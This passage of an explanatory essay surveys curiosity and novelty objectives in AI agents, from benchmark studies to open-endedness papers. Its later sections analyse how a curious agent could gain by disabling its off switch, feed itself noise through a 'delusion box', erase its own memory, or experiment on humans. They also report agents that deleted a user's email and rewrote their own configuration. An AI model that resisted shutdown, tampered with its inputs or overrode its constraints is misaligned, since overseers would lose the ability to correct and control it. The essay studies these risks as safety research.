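|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

In AppWorld, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b saw a command that would give it the solution in 97.54% of attempts, but called it in only 0.53%. Without the solution, it completed only about 40% of these tasks.

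An agent might have good reason to leave such a file alone, for instance if it suspects a trap or thinks that using the solution would be cheating. Another language model read the agents' reasoning just after each discovery. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 5% in which an agent preferred its own approach. Mostly, the agents didn't mention the solution in their reasoning, or mentioned it and moved on. The researchers checked 50 of these judgements by hand and found the quoted evidence correct. Written reasoning may not include everything that influenced a model's choice, but other tests support these findings. On Terminal-Bench, a message asking gpt-oss-120b to reflect at the moment of discovery raised its use of the solution from 37% to 53%, and an instruction to run the file raised it to 95%.

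Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased use of the solution from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench, but barely increased it in AppWorld. Adding a file-editing tool made agents less likely to use the solution, even though it helped them complete more tasks. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes output more random, made almost no difference. Three methods of training agents to use what they found also failed.

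Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability "environmental curiosity", but it differs from the curiosity of an agent rewarded for surprise. The task reward alone gave the agents a reason to try the planted solution. A bonus for untried commands might still have made them call it once, though the study didn't test this. All the models date from 2025, and stronger ones may notice more.

### Is varied output curiosity?

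Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current language-model agents explore by chance, not out of curiosity. Schmidhuber, who proposed the original prediction-error reward, is a co-author. While an agent runs, its language model is a fixed function that maps the text in its context to probabilities for the next token. Raising the temperature, generating many answers and picking the best, or retrieving documents changes the function's input or how the agent samples from its output, but not the function itself. In their view, the agent therefore observes its surroundings without learning a better model of them.

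They propose four criteria for a curious agent and a fifth for an open-ended one, and suggest tests for the first four that don't require looking inside the system. The context window in the table is the amount of text a model can take in at once.

| Criterion | What the agent must do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Compare a prediction made before each action with the result |
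| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions during the episode, because of what it observes | Error on new cases falls more than for an agent that lacks the observations |
| Act to learn | Choose actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions | It prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and stops when researchers remove the curiosity signal |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned beyond the context window | Accuracy survives clearing the context, but not clearing the stored memory too |
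| Choose what to investigate | Decide for itself what is worth predicting | None proposed |

CDE's bonus measures the model's surprise at its own text, so by these criteria it is not curiosity. The Gemini agent that tried to predict its own next action would fail the first criterion for the same reason. Reflexion, which stores notes on past failures, and Voyager, which builds a library of working code in Minecraft, remember what happened, but neither makes predictions that could guide its next action. Systems such as AlphaEvolve, which improves programs against a score, pursue their own subgoals within a problem that humans set, so they do not meet the fifth criterion.

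One objection is that a language model does learn while it runs, because its predictions improve as its context fills with observations. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet the first two criteria, but reply that the agent still doesn't choose actions to improve its predictions, and that the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the context. They cite an experiment that rewarded an agent for the learning progress of a frozen model, which learned only from its context. This method worked only when the agent's actions didn't change the environment.

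Another objection is that reinforcement learning does change the weights. The researchers answer that standard methods change them between training episodes, not during an episode in response to what the agent has just observed, so the change comes too late to affect what the agent investigates next. This answer depends on the training method, and the researchers acknowledge that some newer methods update the model during an episode.

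The argument is partly about what the word "curiosity" should mean, and the criteria don't rank agents by how well they explore. The forward-model agents from the Atari experiments seem to meet the first four criteria, because their forward models trained during play and the models' prediction errors shaped the next actions. RND would fail the first on a strict reading, since it never predicts the effect of an action, yet it explored Montezuma's Revenge far better than the forward-model agent. The criteria are more useful for checking what a system does when its makers call it curious. The third criterion would be a good test for any agent with a novelty bonus.

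### Learning without a task reward

Amayuelas and colleagues say that WorldLLM, an existing system, meets their first four criteria. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) built it for a text game with no task reward, where the player picks up and combines objects. Pouring water on a seed grows a plant, and feeding a grown plant to a baby animal makes the animal grow. A language model predicts the outcome of each action from the current situation and a list of hypotheses in plain English. A second language model proposes better hypotheses, and the system tends to keep those that make the observed outcomes more probable.

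The explorer's only reward is the surprisal of each outcome, $-\log p$, as in the original prediction-error reward. The explorer is a small network, not a language model, with two layers of 64 units, and it reads a symbolic description of the game. The language model only supplies the prediction used to calculate the reward. Amayuelas and colleagues report that prediction error worked best among the intrinsic rewards in this system, and that a learning-progress version did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

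In WorldLLM, unlike in the game-playing agents, repeating an outcome doesn't reduce its reward, because the language model's weights never change. The outcome stays just as surprising until the system finds a hypothesis that predicts it. Judging from this design, an explorer could return indefinitely to an outcome whose rule the system can't put into words, much as a forward-model agent can get stuck on a pattern its network can't represent.

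Levy and colleagues also tested explorers that followed fixed plans in this game. Always trying the most difficult combinations did not lead to strong predictions overall, but moving from easy to difficult ones worked about as well as having experience that matched the test.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes three methods, ECHO, PaW and DGS-WM, that train a language-model agent on task reward and also train it to predict the results of its actions. Unlike a novelty bonus, the added training aims to improve prediction, so the agent gains nothing by seeking out what it can't predict.

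INTUITOR, which Yang and colleagues include in their survey, trains a language model with no outside reward, using the model's certainty about its own answers as the reward instead. This reverses the usual novelty incentive and is closer to the surprise-minimising agents that learned to play Tetris. Yang and colleagues suggest that confidence may suit pretrained models better than novelty, which is hard to define for them. Confidence can also fail as a reward, because a model can be certain of a wrong answer.

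## What the patterns suggest about open-ended novelty objectives

None of the experiments described so far includes a capable agent with an open-ended novelty goal. The curiosity-only agents in games and simulated rooms start out knowing nothing, and the language-model agents, which know a great deal, get no reward for novelty alone. Claims about a capable novelty-seeking agent therefore have to rest on small agents, on mathematical models of ideal ones, or on general argument.

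The small agents differ greatly from an agent built on a language model. They acted in simulators, where their actions had no outside effects. They looked ahead only briefly. With a discount factor of 0.99, an Atari agent gives most weight to about the next seven seconds of play, and with 0.999 to about the next minute. They had no information about an off switch and learned about endings only by going through many of them. Almost everything was new to them at first, whereas an agent built on a language model could already predict a good deal of the world, so it would seek out different things from the start.

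### From avoiding resets to resisting shutdown

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will share some subgoals, such as staying in operation, because an agent can't pursue most goals once it is off. Curiosity fits the thesis, since an agent that is off learns nothing. The Mario agents that dodged enemies may look like an early, small-scale case.

A game agent dies many times and learns that the steps after a death give little reward, whereas the thesis concerns an agent that may never have been off and works out in advance what it would lose. The game results don't show that ability. They do suggest that a curiosity reward could supply a motive to avoid interruption, depending on what follows the interruption and whether the learner counts it.

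Under the same reward formula, whether an agent does better by disabling its off switch can depend on whether the shutdown is final. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.5 a step for as long as it runs, which is worth 50 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. An operator will switch it off in ten steps, and it could spend those steps disabling the switch, earning nothing meanwhile. If the shutdown is final, leaving the switch alone is worth 4.8 and disabling it is worth 45.2. If the shutdown is a pause, after which the agent carries on from the same spot, and the learner ignores the time in between, leaving the switch alone is worth the full 50, while disabling it is still worth 45.2.

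A pause could even become attractive to a forward-model agent, which would get a large reward if the room had changed overnight. But a designer can't truthfully treat every shutdown as a pause. Permanent shutdown and retraining that removes the curiosity both end the agent's future reward, and these are the cases an operator would care about most.

The motive to avoid shutdown shrinks as the agent runs out of things to learn, but that may not change what the agent does. If the expected reward drops from 0.5 to 0.01 a step, every value in the example drops to a fiftieth, and disabling a final shutdown is still worth more than accepting it (0.90 versus 0.10). A curiosity-only agent has nothing else in its reward to weigh against even a small gain. A penalty of 1 for touching the switch would be enough to deter it at 0.01 a step, but at 0.5 a step the penalty would have to exceed 40.

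Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied idealised agents that can take their own destruction into account. Each agent's program is stored in its environment, which can read and overwrite it. They compared several such agents with a "survival agent", which is rewarded only for keeping its original program. They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, because without its program it could not keep choosing informative actions, and that the threat of death makes it more timid.

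Ring and Orseau also argue that the knowledge-seeking agent is not just a survival agent. Staying intact is necessary for learning but doesn't guarantee it. The difference matters in one of their examples, where an action might delete the agent's program for one step and then restore it. The survival agent eventually stops trying that action for good. A knowledge-seeking agent would lose little from a one-step gap, so it should be willing to try the action if the result is informative, although Ring and Orseau don't work out this case.

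The idealised argument supports the worry that a curious agent would have a reason to prevent a final shutdown, but it also suggests that such an agent could tolerate interruptions that an agent driven only to survive would not. The experiments provide little evidence about how agents treat off switches, because none of the curiosity-only agents could influence one and the task-free language-model agents had no reward to lose.

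### From watching noise to altering its own inputs

A game agent that settles beside a source of noise needs the environment to provide one, but a more capable agent might be able to change its own inputs, for instance by tampering with its camera. Ring and Orseau modelled this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an action and a program for the box, and the program turns the true observation into whatever the agent will see. They asked which of four agents would use the box.

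| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal in its input | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal | Fakes them if that is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it can rule out, weighted by probability | Does not use it consistently |

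The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't even need to be sure that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box and $\bar r$ the average reward it would get honestly. Using the box is worth more than $P$, and not using it is worth less than $1 - P(1-\bar r)$, so the agent will use the box no later than when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With an honest reward of 0.5, that is a probability of two thirds.

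The knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to keep looking at the box's output. It starts with a large set of possible worlds and discards those that an observation contradicts. The box shows what the agent programmed it to show, and every possible world with a box in it predicts that output equally well, so the agent can't discard any of them. To narrow the set further, it has to look at the real world. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited for building an artificial general intelligence. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) had introduced this kind of agent as one that explores its world optimally without a teacher.

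The conclusion assumes a deterministic world. In Ring and Orseau's model, a possible world is a program that produces one definite observation in response to a given history, so every surprise is informative. Their agent's formula rewards improbable histories, which an agent in a random world can get by watching dice. The entropy-seeking agents in *AIXIJS*, whose reward is closely related, did much the same with their noisy tile. If the delusion box could draw on true randomness, an agent with this formula could program it to show noise and would have no reason to stop. An agent rewarded for information gain would still have no use for the box.

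Most of the experiments on curiosity-only agents reward prediction error, which random noise can keep high indefinitely. An agent that could write its own input could generate that noise without a television. If it set each pixel of an 84-by-84 screen to black (0) or white (1) at random, a forward model that predicts pixels would make a squared error of 1,764 at every step, however long it trained. Few natural scenes would produce as much error. The maze where standing still filled the view with random pixels gave agents a crude form of this control, and it trapped the curiosity-only BYOL-Explore agent.

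The agent's memory is another weak point, because a curiosity reward depends on what the agent has already learned. An agent that could erase part of its forward model would make familiar states rewarding again. Rewarding information gain doesn't obviously prevent this, because the agent could forget something and learn it again. Ring and Orseau's argument doesn't cover this case, since their agents always keep their complete history. The closest observed behaviour is a loop of repeated deaths in agents that were also rewarded with game points. Each death erased the agent's record of visited places.

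*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends another remedy: defining the agent's values in terms of its model of the world instead of its inputs. The agent then gains nothing by faking an input, because its model includes the fakery. The page acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That argument is weaker for a curious agent, which is designed to spend its time where its model is still poor.

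### Would a curious AI protect people?

Elon Musk has proposed making AI safe by making it curious. In April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson that he would build an AI that tries to understand the universe, and that it would be unlikely to annihilate humans because they are an interesting part of the universe (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*). In July, at the launch of his company xAI, he said on Twitter Spaces that a "maximally curious" AI was probably the safest kind, since to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reports that he considered humanity more interesting than the planets, moons and asteroids combined. Fortune (2023) quotes him predicting that such an AI would be "pro-humanity".

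Musk also had reasons for not programming morality into an AI. He argued that someone would first have to decide whose morality to use, and he worried that training an AI to be good might make it easy to flip into the opposite. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* describes his approach as an alternative to those controls.

The experiments give the proposal some support, because curiosity-only agents do prefer complicated things to simple ones. The agent in the Stanford playroom sought out the objects there, and the DeepMind arm sought out its cubes. But the arm didn't leave the cubes as they were, because disturbing a cube produces more prediction error than looking at one.

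Scott Alexander made the same point about people in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit ...". An AI that finds humans interesting might keep half of them happy and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also dissect a few thousand people and then run simulations, which would take fewer resources than leaving a whole society intact. Shin had come to a similar worry from a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer keeps five people alive to torment them.

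Alexander also argues that interest runs out. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, and then gone back to other experiments. The same could happen with a curiosity reward. Suppose an object gives a reward of 0.5 a step while it is intact, and breaking it gives a single reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, keeping the object is worth 50, so the agent leaves it whole. If the per-step reward halves every 20,000 steps as the model learns, keeping the object is worth less than 10 after about 46,000 steps, and the agent does better to break it. A discount factor of 0.999 delays this until roughly 110,000 steps.

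A defender of Musk's plan could reply that a civilisation, unlike a cube, keeps inventing things, so the reward it offers might never fall low enough for the AI to gain by breaking it. That is a fair reply to the calculation, but it works only if free people are more rewarding than people under experiment, and more rewarding than whatever else the AI could make from the same resources. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the second point for an AI that values truth above all, saying that happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths.

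The comparison also depends on how curiosity is defined. Alexander suspected that most formal definitions have a "curiosity-superstimulus", something that scores very high but that people would find dull. For example, random noise might count as more complex than humans. Experiments with prediction-error and entropy-seeking agents did find an attraction to noise. Rewarding information gain removes this attraction once the agent understands the noise, but the agent can still run out of things to learn about a subject of finite complexity, which brings back the problem of the rats.

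Even with a good definition of curiosity, it would be hard to train an AI to value it. Alexander imagines rewarding an AI for actions that look curious. The AI might learn to value complete knowledge of the solar system, which is easiest to achieve if the solar system is empty. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate matters. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a forum post, likewise argues that maximal curiosity is about as hard to instil as good values. The companion site cites xAI's chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. That episode shows that an instruction can have very bad unintended effects, but Grok was following a prompt, so it isn't evidence about curiosity as a reward.

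The small agents avoid part of this difficulty because a program calculates their reward from a known formula, but their behaviour still surprised the people who wrote it. For instance, OpenAI's researchers didn't expect their forward-model agent in Montezuma's Revenge, which was also rewarded for game points, to get stuck between two rooms.

Alexander thinks the plan also gives up control. An AI that follows orders can be told to try being curious, then told to stop if it starts vivisecting people. If curiosity is its only goal, a later order to stop has no special weight. He liked Musk's reluctance to impose one group's values and would accept understanding the universe as one goal among others, but not as the whole safety plan. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) calls Musk's more recent ideas on the subject "confused at best" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.

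The experiments provide more evidence against the optimistic reading than for it. The agents were drawn to complicated things, interfered with them, and then moved on. The experiments don't show destruction, because the agents had no means of destroying their cubes and no reason to model a cube's later value.

### Unpredictable by definition

A curious agent pursues whatever it can't yet predict. People who study open-ended systems, which are meant to keep producing new things without a fixed end point, have built a similar idea into their definition. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's expected error in predicting product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. Novelty means that for any $t$ and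 any later $T$ there is a still later product $T'$ with

$$\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T),$$

and learnability means that for all $t < t' < T$

$$\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T).$$

In words, products get harder to predict for an observer who stops watching, and easier for one who has seen more of them.

The definition excludes a television showing static, because nothing more is novel once the observer has learned that the picture is random. It also excludes a television that switches to an arbitrary new kind of randomness at each press of a button, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. The observer is outside the system, whereas a curiosity-only agent measures surprise with its own model, so the agent could be endlessly surprised by things that its observers find boring.

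Hughes and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, because it would have to keep finding solutions that people haven't found. They don't think present systems meet that standard. AdA, an agent that learned from tasks rather than from curiosity alone, trained in a 3D world with 25 billion task variants but stopped producing much that was new after about a month. They also concede the safety problem, describing open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design".

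In *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026, first posted 2025) start from the same definition and argue that unpredictability is built into open-ended systems. There will always be future products that the observer finds less likely than the current ones, and a safety check made today covers only today's kind of product. An ordinary reinforcement-learning system, by contrast, has a fixed reward, which gives people some idea of how it will develop.

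Under the definition, an open-ended system may or may not become harder to predict for an observer who keeps watching, as two invented error functions show. The first, $\ell(t,T) = T - t$, satisfies both novelty and learnability. An observer who stopped watching at the start does worse and worse, but one who keeps watching always predicts the next product with an error of 1. The second, $\ell(t,T) = T^2 - t^2$, also satisfies both conditions, but the error on the next product is $2t+1$, which grows without limit even for an observer who keeps watching. A system that is harder to predict is also not necessarily more harmful. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their condition for losing alignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it needs a separate measure of human values.

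The paper's real-world examples of precursors to open-ended AI don't settle the matter either. In one, an agent running on OpenClaw, a framework for autonomous agents, began deleting a user's email after memory compression discarded an instruction to ask first. In the other, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed two weeks later. Both are good evidence that long-running agents can lose or rewrite their constraints, but neither agent is reported to have had a novelty reward.

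The positions in the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Hughes and colleagues want safety and open-endedness pursued together, and consider solving the safety problems a minimum requirement for any system worth building. Sheth and colleagues say in one place that the risks must be dealt with before further development, and in another that they don't want development broadly constrained. They are firmest about deployment where a failure could be severe or irreversible.

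Both papers also suggest similar safeguards, including human feedback during the search and methods for making the products understandable. Hughes and colleagues treat understanding as part of the goal, since a system isn't open-ended for people if they can no longer learn from its products. They also suggest penalties for large side effects. Sheth and colleagues add limits on how much more complex each product may be than the last, monitors that use little compute and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones, and oversight that changes along with the system.

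Some of these safeguards conflict with the novelty objective. Sheth and colleagues propose keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe. An agent confined to a fixed safe region will eventually run out of new things to find, and expanding the region requires someone to judge whether each extension is safe before the agent has tried it.
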